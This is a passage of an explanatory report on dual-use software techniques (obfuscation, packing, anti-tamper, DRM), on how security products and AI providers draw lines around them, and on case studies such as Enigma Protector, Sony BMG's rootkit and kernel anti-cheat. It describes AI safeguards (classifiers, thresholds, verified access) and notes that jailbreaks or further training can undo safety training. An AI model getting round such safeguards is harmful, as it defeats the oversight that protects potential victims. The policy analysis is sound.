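# Drawing lines around software techniques that serve both attackers and defenders

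## Techniques that serve attackers and defenders alike

A dual-use technique is a software method that has substantial legitimate uses but also helps attackers. Computer security has many of them. A company that wants to stop rivals from copying its program needs code that outsiders cannot easily read, and so does a gang that wants to stop antivirus firms from analysing its malware. A tester whom a bank pays to break into its network uses much the same tools as a thief. Governments, courts and security companies have long had to decide which uses of such methods to accept. Companies that run AI models now face the same decision because people ask the models to write, explain and change this kind of code. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 essay from the AI security company Irregular, describes a typical case in which a question about how to exploit a heap overflow, a common kind of memory error,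 could come from a defensive researcher or from a well-funded hacking group in the middle of a campaign.

### Basic vocabulary

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone could use to make it do what its owner does not want. NIST, the US standards institute, lists more than a dozen official definitions on its *vulnerability* page, and many cover procedures and internal controls as well as code. A help desk that resets passwords for any caller is a vulnerability in this sense, just as a programming error is.

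An exploit is a technique for breaching a system's security through a weakness in it, and in everyday use the word also means the code that does this. CISA's *Explore Terms*, the US cybersecurity agency's glossary, defines malware as software that compromises a system "by performing an unauthorized function or process". A penetration test is an attempt to break into a system to find out how secure it is. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, adds that the tester does this "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". A red team is a group of testers who imitate real attackers with the system owner's permission, usually against a whole organisation and its defenders.

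The definitions of malware and red team already depend on permission, which a red team has and malware lacks, so the same program can be malware in one case and not in another. Remote-control software is an administration tool when an IT department installs it on its own laptops, but it is malware when a stranger installs it secretly.

Reverse engineering means studying a finished program to work out how it functions, usually without its source code. Antivirus analysts do this to detect malware, and software pirates do it to remove copy protection from commercial products. Malware authors and commercial software vendors therefore both have reason to protect their programs against reverse engineering, and four of the five techniques below provide some form of that protection.

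### Five techniques

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand. Software companies obfuscate their products to guard trade secrets and licence checks. The hacking group OilRig used SmartAssembly, a commercial obfuscator, on part of its OopsIE trojan, according to *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020), an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods.

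A packer compresses or encrypts a program and restores it in memory when the program runs. Packers began as a way to make files smaller, according to a textbook from Packt, and many developers now pack their software to protect the code (Mertens, 2021, *The UPX Packer Will Never Die!*). During the 2016 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the Russian hacking group Sandworm used the free packer UPX on a copy of Mimikatz, a tool that extracts passwords from Windows computers.

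Anti-tamper protection detects or resists attempts to change or inspect a program while it runs. In January 2024 the Japanese game publisher Capcom reportedly added one such product, Enigma Protector, to an older game to stop players' modifications and cheating tools, then withdrew it after complaints about performance (Rock Paper Shotgun, *Resident Evil Revelations update reportedly adds DRM to decade-old game, breaks it*). The Chinese hacking group APT41 used a comparable product, VMProtect, to slow the reverse engineering of its malware in a campaign against US state governments.

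Digital rights management, or DRM, sets technical limits on how a buyer can copy or use software or media. Capcom puts a DRM product called Denuvo on most of its large releases, and has also bought Enigma Protector. Products that enforce such limits also hide code, which makes them useful to attackers. The group Molerats used Enigma Protector to wrap Spark, a backdoor that it delivered to government and telecommunications organisations.

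A proof of concept (PoC) is code that shows a vulnerability is real. Researchers publish PoCs so that software makers can't dismiss their reports and defenders can check whether a fix works. Attackers read them too. *Killing me gently* (2026), from the Slovak antivirus company ESET, describes a ransomware gang called the Gentlemen that often built newly published PoCs into its own tools within days. Adapting a PoC in this way turns it into a weaponized exploit, which is reliable and complete enough to use against real targets.

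### The same packer on a game and on ransomware

On 3 February 2026 Capcom updated its remake of the game *Resident Evil 4* and replaced its Denuvo DRM with Enigma Protector. Capcom removed Enigma 28 days later, after players reported that the game ran more slowly, according to PCGamesN's *Capcom ditches Resident Evil 4 Remake's new, performance-choking DRM*. For Capcom and its customers, the dispute was about frame rates, and GamingOnLinux's *Resident Evil 4 remake has the Enigma Protector DRM removed* (2026) treats the removal as a welcome concession to fans. Older Capcom titles such as *Resident Evil 5* kept Enigma.

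In the same month, ESET's researchers found a previously undocumented tool that shuts down security software on a victim's computers before ransomware runs. They found it in an intrusion by a partner of the Gentlemen, one of the five most active ransomware gangs in the first quarter of 2026. The gang rents its ransomware to partners, who keep 90% of each ransom. ESET found either Enigma or a competing product, Themida, on a significant portion of the gang's tools of this type, and MITRE lists both products as used on the ransomware itself.

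The Enigma layer hides the program underneath, in both the game and the ransomware, from anyone who opens the file. A security product that blocked every file with this layer would have blocked a popular game, and one that allowed every such file would have let ransomware through. Other packing tools create the same problem. MITRE's entry on packing lists more than a hundred hacking groups, campaigns and pieces of malware, many of which used UPX, Themida, VMProtect or other products that anyone can download or buy.

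Unpacking a program often shows whether it is malicious. An analyst who unpacks ransomware finds routines that encrypt a victim's files, and Irregular cites non-standard encryption across large parts of a file system as behaviour that typically indicates ransomware and seldom a privacy measure. But unpacking does not help when honest and criminal users run the same underlying program, which is almost inevitable in penetration testing. Irregular's examples are Wireshark, which records network traffic, and Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits. Attackers and defenders use both every day.

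An AI model usually has less information than the analyst. A user can ask for help with the packing step alone, without ever showing the model the program.

### Six criteria for drawing a line

When code alone does not show whether software is for attack or defense, a rule must also rely on something else. Six criteria recur, alone or in combination, in criminal law, industry practice, export rules and the policies of AI companies.

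1. The technique itself: a rule can name a method, such as packing, and treat every use of it alike.
2. Design purpose: a rule can depend on what the maker of a tool built or sold it to do.
3. Authorization: a rule can depend on whether the owner of a system gave permission, with a stated scope, to test or change it.
4. Intent: a rule can depend on what the user means to achieve.
5. Effect: a rule can depend on what the act does to computers, data and people.
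6. Uplift: a rule can depend on what a person can do with a model's help beyond what other available tools already allow.

Enigma shows that two uses of a tool can match on some of these factors and differ on others. The technique and the design purpose are the same for Capcom and for the Gentlemen, since both bought or copied a product that its maker sells to protect software. Authorization differs because Capcom altered its own game, while the gang runs its tools on computers without their owners' consent. Intent and effect also differ, and a slower game does less harm than locking a company out of its files. A model that explained what Enigma does would give either of them little uplift, because the product is sold openly.

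Uplift is the least familiar of the six, and the only one whose answer changes when someone else releases a better tool. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, measures it against the scanners, public exploit collections and rival models that an attacker could already use. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a popular logging library that became public in December 2021. A model that could find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have helped an attacker a great deal. The same ability gives an attacker nothing today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

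Companies also use the idea to decide when a whole model needs stronger safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reproduces the thresholds of six large developers, all of them members. Amazon's refers to "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" for a moderately skilled person, while other companies write "significant" or "meaningful". The Forum concedes that nobody has agreed on what these adjectives mean, so each developer uses its own judgment.

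### Four places where an AI provider can act

If a user asks a model for help packing a Windows program, the provider can apply its line to that request through its usage policy, the model's training, classifiers, or limits on who gets access.

The usage policy sets out what users may and may not do. It doesn't act on requests as they arrive, but it gives the provider grounds to close an account afterwards and supplies the rule that engineers then try to build into the software. The rule need not be a plain yes or no. Irregular lists five possible responses to a doubtful request: allowing it, allowing it under monitoring, allowing it after checking the user's identity, refusing it, and refusing it with further monitoring.

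Training acts inside the model. Developers first show the model examples of good answers and of refusals, then reward the answers that human or AI judges prefer. The model then tends to answer the packing question, decline it, or take a middle course called safe completion in the industry, such as explaining what packers do without giving operational instructions. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this training changes the surface of the model's behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place. Further training can undo the change, and so can a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past the safeguards.

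A classifier is an AI system, separate from the main model, that screens requests or answers and can block them. It may be a general language model with written instructions, a smaller model trained for the task, or a probe, which is a lightweight program that monitors the main model's internal activity for signs of harmful content. A trained classifier typically estimates the probability that a text is harmful, and the system blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more misuse but also causes more false refusals, in which a model or classifier blocks a legitimate request. Anthropic trains its classifiers to distinguish four categories of cybersecurity request, from prohibited to benign. Safeguards can also redirect requests instead of blocking them. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reported that when Anthropic launched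 Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards handed certain cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Access control determines which model a person can reach and which safeguards apply before they type a request. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios noted that it was the same underlying model as Fable 5. This report uses the term "verified access" for programs of this kind, which loosen safeguards for users who prove who they are and what work they do.

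A trained model or a classifier mostly has only the words of the conversation to work from, and a user without authorization can claim it as easily as one who has it. The Frontier Model Forum calls detecting malicious intent in cybersecurity "very difficult" and advises developers to look for other clues, such as who the user is and what kind of system the work targets. Identity checks supply some of this information, as does monitoring over time, which Anthropic uses as a further layer. A request for an advanced technique is less suspicious from an account with a long record of defensive research than from a new one. Identity checks also have weaknesses. People can forge credentials or change employers, an insider at a respectable firm can misuse the firm's access, and small organisations may lack the staff to get through the vetting.

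## Code obfuscation and packing

Obfuscated code stays convoluted when it runs, while a packed program returns to its original form in memory. Commercial products such as Themida and VMProtect combine the two techniques. Honest developers use both very widely, so security products often face the problem that Enigma poses.

### Kinds of obfuscation

*A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (Collberg, Thomborson and Low, 1997) set out a vocabulary that researchers still use. Its example is Alice, a small developer who sells a program over the internet, and Bob, a rival who wants its best algorithms. Copyright law covers the program, but Alice may not be able to afford to sue a larger company, and she may never notice that Bob has copied an algorithm. Her safest choice is to keep the program on her own server and sell access to it. If it has to run on customers' computers, she can obfuscate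 it. Collberg and colleagues concede that this only makes Bob's work slower and more expensive, and that he will always succeed if he has enough time and determination.

"A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations" defines an obfuscating transformation as one that turns a program P into a program P′ with the same observable behaviour. If P finishes normally, P′ must also finish and produce the same output. If P crashes or never stops, P′ need not do the same. "Observable" means what the user experiences, so P′ may run more slowly or use more memory. It may even create files or send messages over the internet that P did not, as long as the user does not notice, so a definition written for honest developers also permits hidden activity.

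The taxonomy sorts transformations by the information they target. It mentions decompilers, tools that turn a compiled program back into something close to readable source code.

| Kind | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Formatting, comments and names | Replacing a descriptive function name with a single letter |
| Data | How the program stores information | Splitting one variable into several |
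| Control | The order and grouping of the program's steps | Breaking up a function and scattering its parts |
| Preventive | Features that reverse-engineering tools depend on | Exploiting a weakness in a known decompiler |

Many control transformations depend on an opaque predicate, a true-or-false test whose result the obfuscator knows in advance but an analyst's tool cannot easily work out. For example, x²(x+1)² is divisible by 4 for every whole number x, because either x or x+1 is even. A program that tests this always takes the same branch. A tool that cannot prove this has to analyze both branches, and the unused one can contain misleading code.

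One of the most effective techniques catalogued by Collberg and colleagues is now usually called virtualization. It translates part of a program into instructions for an invented processor. The finished program includes an interpreter to run those instructions, and a reverse engineer has to understand the interpreter before understanding the program. Each layer of interpretation makes the code roughly ten times slower, so Collberg and colleagues recommend the technique only for small or very sensitive parts. Virtualization is now a standard commercial feature, and VMProtect extended its version to more processor instructions in a February 2026 release.

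### Potency, resilience and cost

Collberg and colleagues judge a transformation by its potency, resilience and cost. Potency is how much harder the transformation makes the program for a person to understand. They define it as E(P′)/E(P) − 1, where P is the original program, P′ is the transformed one and E is a measure of complexity, such as the program's length, the number of true-or-false tests in it or how deeply those tests nest. A transformation is potent if this value is above zero. If obfuscation raises the number of tests from 20 to 50, potency by that measure is 50/20 − 1 = 1.5.

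A developer could easily get a high potency score by adding hundreds of pointless tests, such as whether 5 equals 2, but a simple tool could delete them all. Resilience measures how well a transformation withstands such a tool, called a deobfuscator. It combines the effort of writing the deobfuscator with the time and memory the tool needs to run. The levels of resilience, from lowest to highest, are trivial, weak, strong, full and one-way. A one-way transformation destroys information, so nobody can reverse it. Removing a program's formatting is one-way but has low potency, because readers learn little from formatting about what code does. Scrambling names is also one-way, and it confuses readers much more.

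Cost is the extra time and memory the obfuscated program needs. A transformation is "free" if the extra is constant, "cheap" if it grows in proportion to n, the size of the task, "costly" if it grows as a higher power of n, and "dear" if it grows exponentially.

According to *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (2023), researchers have no universally accepted way to define or quantify potency, resilience or stealth (how hard the protection is to notice). A rule that allowed light obfuscation but banned strong obfuscation would therefore have no agreed scale for separating the two.

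### Minification and encryption

Minification shrinks code so that it downloads and runs faster. It removes spaces, line breaks and comments, and it shortens the names of variables and functions. The Register (2018) describes it as a form of obfuscation that generally isn't an attempt to disguise anything. Layout obfuscators also shorten names, so the two techniques differ mostly in purpose.

ProGuard, a free tool included with the standard Android development software, shrinks and obfuscates apps at the same time. *A Large Scale Investigation of Obfuscation Use in Google Play* (Wermke, Reaves and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 308 Android developers, 101 of whom explained why they had used obfuscation. Of these, 63 wanted to protect intellectual property, another 18 needed ProGuard's optimization features, and 14 used it only because it was already installed and easy to use. Inspecting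 a finished app would not show which of these reasons its developer had.

Encryption makes data unusable without a key. It protects code much better than obfuscation as long as the key stays secret, but a computer cannot run encrypted code. The program must first decrypt itself on the user's machine, where the user can copy the result. Collberg and colleagues conclude that encryption protects software only when decryption and execution both happen inside hardware. Digital rights management has the same problem whenever it must protect a product from the device's owner. Some obfuscators encrypt the text inside an app, such as its messages and web addresses. Wermke and colleagues note that this deters simple searches but cannot hide sensitive information, because the app must include the means to decrypt it.

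### What theory allows

Collberg and colleagues hoped for obfuscation that, like modern encryption, would be quick to apply and impractically slow to undo. In 2001 Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that the strongest version of this goal is impossible. No obfuscator can turn every program into a "virtual black box", whose code reveals only what someone could learn by feeding the program inputs and reading its outputs.

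The proof constructs programs that no obfuscator can protect in this way. One program, the lock, contains a long random password and a secret reply. It outputs the reply when given the password, and zero otherwise. A second program, the tester, takes another program as input, runs it on the password, and outputs 1 if that program returns the correct reply.

Someone who can only run the lock and the tester, without seeing their code, will almost certainly never guess the password, so the lock will look like a program that always outputs zero. But someone who has the lock's code can feed it to the tester, which will output 1. This works even if the lock is obfuscated, because the obfuscated lock must still give the right reply to the password. The lock's code therefore reveals something that merely running it would not. A further step in the proof combines the lock and the tester into a single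 program.

The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works on every program, but not good protection for a particular licence check or game engine. The lock is an artificial example, but Barak and colleagues also built encryption and signature schemes that no obfuscator can protect, so the problem extends to programs that people might want to hide.

Cryptographers then turned to a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same output for the same input, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. This doesn't guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden, but cryptographers have shown how to build many other tools from it. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published the first construction whose security follows from well-studied assumptions about the difficulty of certain mathematical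 problems, but it was far too slow for commercial software. The obfuscators that companies buy come with no such proof, and an analyst with enough time can defeat them.

### How packing works

A packer compresses or encrypts a program's code and data and stores them in a new file with a short unpacking routine. When a user opens the file, this routine runs first, restores the original program in memory and jumps to its starting point. The program then behaves as it did before packing. An analyst who examines the file on disk sees little more than the unpacking routine and a block of unreadable data.

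*When Malware is Packin’ Heat*, a 2020 conference paper by Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, describes six levels of packer complexity. The free packer UPX belongs to the simplest level, in which one routine restores the whole program at once. Other packers work through several layers. The most complex reveal only a fragment of the program at a time, sometimes a single instruction, so the complete original is never in memory all at once.

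Packing is easiest to recognize while a program runs, because the program writes new code into memory and then executes it. Security companies watch for this by running files in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malware can do no damage. This method, called dynamic analysis, needs a lot of computing power, and some malware behaves harmlessly when it detects a sandbox. Static analysis, which examines a file without running it, needs much less, but on a packed file it reveals mainly the packing.

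### How common they are in ordinary software

Wermke and colleagues looked for obfuscation in 1,762,868 free apps from Google Play, mainly by searching for the pattern of meaningless names that ProGuard and similar tools produce. They found it in 64.51% of the apps, but in many of these only a ready-made library for advertising, audio or Facebook logins was obfuscated. Developers had obfuscated their app's own main code in just 24.92% of all the apps. This share was higher among the most popular apps and reached half of the 160 apps with at least 100 million downloads.

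Some developers want to obfuscate their apps but fail. In the survey, 48% of respondents said they had obfuscated at least one app. Wermke and colleagues then asked 70 developers to protect two sample apps with ProGuard. Most completed the simple task, but 78% failed the realistic one, and 38% mistakenly believed they had succeeded.

In a newer paper, *An Empirical Study of Code Obfuscation Practices in the Google Play Store*, Niroshan, Seneviratne and Seneviratne (2025) trained a classifier to recognize the output of several obfuscators and ran it on 548,967 apps last updated between 2016 and 2023. It classified 56.25% of them as obfuscated, rising to about 66% for 2023. Among the top 1,000 apps, the share was about 93%. Casino games had the highest rate of any category, at 80%, which Niroshan and colleagues attribute to the money and personal data these apps handle.

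The two studies are hard to compare. Niroshan and colleagues examined each app as a whole, including its libraries, so their figures should be compared with the earlier 64.51%, not the 24.92%. Their classifier was 87% to 92% accurate on three sets of apps held out of its training, but those sets contained only 29 apps without obfuscation, too few to establish its false-alarm rate. Even so, both studies found obfuscated code in more than half of Android apps.

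Packing is similarly widespread on Windows. Aghakhani and colleagues found packing in 75% of malicious files and as many as 50% of benign ones in three years of data from a security company. They also cite a study of three million web downloads from 2014, in which 58% of malicious files and 54% of benign files used a known packer. Packing alone is weak evidence that a file is malicious, since it multiplies the odds by only about 1.07 (58/54) on the 2014 figures and 1.5 (75/50) on the security company's.

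### Detectors that learn the wrong lesson

Many antivirus products treat packing as strong evidence of malware. Their makers train a classifier on files labeled "benign" or "malicious", and it learns which features go with each label. If most of the packed files in the training data are malware, the classifier can score well simply by recognizing packers.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested how packing affects static malware classifiers, using 50,724 Windows programs known to be benign or malicious, which they also packed with nine widely used packers. A classifier trained on unpacked benign files and packed malware wrongly flagged 2.64% of new unpacked benign files but 23.40% of packed ones. In a second experiment, they took all the benign training files from one group of packers and all the malware from another, then swapped the groups for the test. Accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.57%,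 far worse than guessing, because the classifier had learned to identify the packer and ignored the program inside.

The classifier did better when its training data contained equal numbers of benign and malicious packed files, spread evenly over the same packers. It then wrongly flagged about 12% of benign files and missed about 11% of malware. It could tell them apart because most packers leave traces of the original program in the new file, such as parts of its headers. These traces are statistically useful but often have nothing to do with what the program does. When the researchers left one packer out of the training data and tested the classifier on it, the false alarm rate stayed near 5% for some packers but reached 83% for another. A classifier trained only on files from the nine packers missed about 42% of the packed malware that the researchers had collected in the wild, where criminals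 often write their own packers.

Commercial products did worse. In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted thousands of packed files to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines. The six engines they examined, which relied on machine learning and static analysis, flagged between 67% and 92% of the benign files, depending on the engine and the packer, and flagged malware at nearly the same rate. One engine flagged 91.14% of the benign files and 91.16% of the malicious files packed with PELock, so its verdict on those files gave almost no information about whether they were harmful.

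Aghakhani and colleagues also packed 613 programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10 with Themida, and more than ten engines flagged 564 of them. Errors like these can spread, because academics often use VirusTotal's verdicts to label training data for new detectors. The tests are several years old and cover engines that never run the file, so they don't describe products that also observe a program's behaviour. The researchers recommend combining both kinds of analysis.

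A classifier that screens requests to an AI model could also learn to treat packing as a sign of an attack. If nearly all of its training examples about packing came from attackers, it would tend to block requests from game studios too. Anthropic's policy lists obfuscation and packing under defense evasion.

### Banning the technique: the Chrome Web Store

In October 2018 Google banned obfuscated code from extensions, the small programs that add features to its Chrome browser. Google's *Code Readability Requirements* for the Chrome Web Store state that developers "must not obfuscate code or conceal functionality of their extension". The ban also covers any code an extension downloads later. Google still allows minification by removing spaces and comments, shortening names and merging files. In terms of the 1997 taxonomy, Google allows most layout transformations and bans the rest.

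Google justified the ban by stating that more than 70% of the malicious and policy-violating extensions it blocked contained obfuscated code, according to a participant in the developers' forum thread *Readable code for Review, but obfuscated for users* (Ilia P, 2023). Without knowing what share of harmless extensions also contained such code, nobody can say how many honest developers the ban affected for each malicious one. A ban on obfuscation also does nothing about the remaining blocked extensions, up to 30%, that contained no obfuscated code.

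The rule does make it easier for competitors to copy honest developers' code. Ilia P, who started the thread, was willing to show readable code to Google's reviewers but did not want competitors to take it, and asked why Google doesn't obfuscate extensions after review. Another developer made much the same proposal in *How Does Google Protect Chrome Extension Code?* (2025). Obfuscating extensions after review would protect trade secrets, but outside researchers could no longer easily check what an extension does. Google would also have to run the obfuscator itself, since otherwise a developer could submit one program for review and publish another.

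The ban has at least changed what sellers of obfuscation tools tell their customers. *Browser Extensions*, a page from the seller JavaScript Obfuscator, advises Chrome Web Store publishers not to obfuscate because "you'll be rejected". Google can enforce the ban because it runs the store and reviews what goes into it. No company has similar control over Windows software, which people can download from anywhere.

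### Marking the source: taggants and code signing

Antivirus companies also considered judging each packer separately. In a talk at the industry's Virus Bulletin conference, Mody (2010) suggested looking at a packer's properties, its use in legitimate software and its maker's willingness to cooperate. But Enigma, Themida and VMProtect each have both honest and criminal customers, so any verdict on one of these packers will be wrong for some of its customers.

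The Software Taggant System, a project of the engineering association IEEE, was an attempt to judge packed files by the customer who packed them. Explosives makers add physical markers called taggants to their products so that investigators can trace them to the manufacturer. Kennedy and Muttik, of the antivirus companies Symantec and McAfee, applied the idea to packers. A participating packer adds a cryptographic mark to every file, which identifies the customer's licence. If an antivirus company finds the mark on malware, it can blacklist that licence without harming the packer's other customers. Their 2012 *IEEE Software Taggant System* listed 14 security companies and ten packer makers behind the project, including the makers of Enigma, Themida and VMProtect.

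Taggants were meant to make abusing packers expensive. Before them, a criminal could keep repacking the same malware with a pirated or trial copy of a packer at almost no cost. *Economic Sanctions on Malware* (Muttik, 2016) explains that packer makers blacklist their trial versions before release. A criminal would then have to buy a new licence after each discovery or switch to a packer without taggants, whose files antivirus products would gradually trust less.

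That last part depended on wide adoption, which had not happened by 2016. Muttik, who had reason to present the project favourably, reported steady growth but called the number of files with taggants "a drop in the ocean". He also cited a game-theory analysis by Singh and Lakhotia, which found that packer makers might profit from secretly selling criminals a version without the mark. Kennedy's *IEEE Anti-Malware Support Service*, from the same year, presented taggants mainly as a way to reduce false alarms on legitimate packed files. Three years later, the six engines that Aghakhani and colleagues tested still raised false alarms on most such files.

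At least one packer maker kept working on the feature. Softpedia's *What's new in The Enigma Protector 7.40 Build 20230424* records a new taggant option in a January 2018 version. But the scheme did not cover packers that criminals wrote themselves, and it did not stop criminals from using the participating products. The Gentlemen ransomware gang was still using Enigma or Themida on its tools in 2026.

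Code signing applies a similar idea to all kinds of software. A developer buys a certificate and uses it to add a digital signature to each program. The signature shows where the program came from and reveals any later change. Windows warns users who install unsigned software, and since Windows Vista it has required signatures on drivers, the programs that control hardware. Muttik argues that this makes misbehaviour cost money. The cheapest certificate cost about $75 in 2016, and antivirus companies could blacklist it as soon as someone used it to sign malware.

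He supports the argument by comparing phone platforms. Apple charged developers $99 and had almost no malware, Google Play charged $25 and had a little, and independent Android stores charged nothing and had a serious malware problem. But Apple also signs every app itself and can remove any of them at once, so the fee alone does not explain why it had so little malware.

Muttik's data show a steady rise in malware and unwanted programs with valid signatures. Some attackers steal certificates, and Muttik describes malware that searches infected computers for them. Aghakhani and colleagues note that valid signatures helped the LockerGoga ransomware and the Stuxnet and Flame cyberweapons get past antivirus software. MITRE's *Subvert Trust Controls* (2020) also describes the 3CX attack, in which criminals used a code-signing certificate while spreading malware through a software supplier.

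Muttik examined the 15 certificates that appeared most often on malware and unwanted programs. Some had leaked or been stolen, but others belonged to companies that distribute adware, software that shows unwanted advertising. These companies had bought their certificates legitimately, and the signatures on their programs correctly identified them.

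## Anti-tamper protection and digital rights management

Code signing helps a computer's owner judge whether to trust a program. Anti-tamper protection and DRM deal with the opposite problem, in which a company has to run its program on a computer it does not own, for a user it may not trust. Researchers call the threat a man-at-the-end attack, because the attacker holds the device and can inspect or change what is on it. The attacker is often the lawful owner of the device and the copy of the program. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) says that many defences, as with obfuscation, aim only to slow such an attacker down.

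### How the protections work

An integrity check detects changes to a program. The developer runs each finished file through a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file does. The program later recomputes the fingerprints on the user's machine, and a mismatch means someone has altered a file, perhaps to remove a licence check. Some products also check the program in memory, since a user can change the running copy without altering the files. But the check is also code on the user's machine, so a skilled user can alter it too. Developers respond by obfuscating the checks, adding others that detect changes to the first ones, or comparing the results on a server the user does not control.

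A debugger pauses a running program and shows what is in its memory. Programmers use debuggers to find errors, and reverse engineers use them to follow code that obfuscation has made unreadable on disk. Protected programs often check for a debugger and shut down or crash on purpose when they find one. This protects trade secrets and makes the other checks harder to locate. Malware authors also use debugger detection to make their code harder to analyze.

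A licence check ties a program to a purchase. The program typically sends details of the customer's account and computer to the publisher's server, which returns a digitally signed licence for that machine. The program can verify the signature but cannot forge one. The DRM product Denuvo combines a licence check with anti-tamper protection so that a pirate cannot simply delete the check. This protects sales, but a paying customer can lose access if the server shuts down.

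Streaming services encrypt their films and send the key separately, in a licence that can carry conditions such as an expiry date. A sealed component of the media player uses the key to decrypt the film and passes the pictures to the screen without giving the viewer a usable file. On many phones and televisions this component runs in isolated hardware, which nearly meets Collberg and colleagues' condition for encryption to work. Services often send only lower-resolution video to devices without such hardware.

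Banking apps use several of these methods together. A typical app checks that nobody has modified it and that no debugger is running, and it may request a signed statement from the phone that the operating system is unaltered. These checks usually benefit the customer, because a thief who gets a modified app onto the phone could empty the account. But a phone can fail the same check whether its owner deliberately installed a different operating system or a criminal took it over.

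Who counts as an attacker or a defender depends on whose interests the protection serves. A bank and its customer mostly want the same thing, but a film studio and a viewer who wants a backup copy do not. In an online game, the protection also serves the other players. The University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* points out that a cheater, unlike the victim of a virus, will help the attack succeed. Authorization is a hard criterion to apply here because the device and the copyright have different owners, and each can refuse what the other permits.

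### The Sony BMG rootkit

In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold music CDs with copy-protection programs, called XCP and MediaMax, that installed themselves on customers' Windows computers. In late October Mark Russinovich, a Windows expert, ran a routine security scan on one of his computers and found what looked like a rootkit, a type of malware that hides signs of an intrusion. Felten and Halderman describe in *Digital Rights Management, Spyware, and Security* how he traced it to a Sony BMG disc.

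To keep customers from removing it, XCP hid every file whose name began with certain characters, no matter who had put the file there. Within weeks, malware authors were using this to hide their own programs, and some *World of Warcraft* players used it to hide cheats from the game's anti-cheat software. MediaMax installed files even if the customer refused the licence agreement. Both programs reported to a remote server which disc the customer was playing, and neither came with an uninstaller.

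The uninstallers that Sony BMG later issued opened serious new security holes. The company recalled millions of discs and faced class actions and government investigations. In *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, Halderman and Felten found flaws in the DRM software that weakened its copy protection and others that endangered users.

A rule based on design purpose or intent would have accepted XCP, since Sony BMG wanted only to limit the copying of its own music. A rule based on effect would have rejected it, as would a rule based on authorization if the permission had to come from the computer's owner. Sony BMG could license its recordings on its own terms, but that did not authorize it to hide files on other people's computers.

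### Kernel-level anti-cheat

Cheats for online shooting games mostly show a player where opponents are, even behind walls, or aim the player's weapon automatically. To catch them, many game companies run anti-cheat software in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Ordinary programs are isolated from one another, but kernel software can inspect all of them and block any cheats it finds. Riot Games' Vanguard, which protects *Valorant*, starts when the computer boots so that no cheat can load first, which means it runs even when nobody is playing.

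Dorner and Klausner (2024), in *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit*, scored four such systems on seven properties of rootkits. They called a system "rootkit-like" if it had at least four of these properties. For comparison, they scored Flame, a real rootkit discovered in the Middle East in 2012.

| Property | BattlEye | Easy Anti-Cheat | FACEIT | Vanguard | Flame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
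| Evades or hides from other software | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses virtualization to obscure its code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Starts with the computer | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Allows remote control | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Sends out data about the system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulates network traffic | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Is hard to remove completely | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
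| Total | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The totals depend on debatable choices. All seven properties have equal weight, and one of them is a form of obfuscation that ordinary commercial software also uses. FACEIT got its point for removal because it lacked clear instructions. Vanguard got none for remote control, although Riot can disable or uninstall it remotely. Dorner and Klausner also relied partly on cheat developers' forums, because the companies publish little about how their systems work.

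FACEIT, an anti-cheat system that players install to join competitive gaming leagues, has the same total score as Flame, which spies install in secret. None of the seven properties is whether the user agreed to the installation, so a score for behaviour alone does not separate the two programs. Players know that these games come with anti-cheat software, whereas Sony BMG's customers did not know about XCP. Players' consent is still limited, because the only alternative is not to play and few players can judge what a kernel program does.

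Kernel access also creates risks for people who never cheat. FACEIT told players to switch off a Windows feature that protects sensitive parts of memory. In 2022 the security company Trend Micro reported that criminals had used the anti-cheat driver from the game *Genshin Impact* to shut down antivirus software before deploying ransomware. The driver had a valid signature, so Windows accepted it even on computers that had never had the game. But anti-cheat software can also protect its users. According to *Watching the Watchers*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, anti-cheat systems commonly block methods that the hacking groups Scattered Spider and Lazarus have used in real intrusions.

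Collins and colleagues tested the anti-cheat systems of 11 popular shooting games. They ran 14 experiments on each game, such as altering a file or injecting code, and ranked the games by how their systems responded. Stronger protection was associated with higher cheat prices (a correlation of 0.948, where 1 would be a perfect match) and with less time in which cheats worked (−0.765). Over 37 days, cheats for *Valorant*, which ranked first, were available 50% of the time on average, compared with 86.2% for *Counter-Strike 2*, which ranked near the bottom.

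Eleven games are a small sample, and a correlation does not prove that the protection caused the prices. Every game had working cheats. Kernel access was not always decisive, since *Overwatch 2* scored well without it, while the kernel-level system in *Call of Duty: Warzone* missed all the kernel-based tests.

Companies can also look for cheating in their own servers' records of what every player does, which requires no special access to players' computers. *Identify As A Human Does* (2024) proposes such a system and argues that cheaters can falsify data on their own computers but still have to outperform other players to win. Collins and colleagues doubt that server-side detection can replace protection on the player's computer, because newer aimbots imitate human movements. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025) adds that the best detection results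 often depend on large sets of labelled data, which smaller studios often cannot afford.

### Section 1201: the act and the tools

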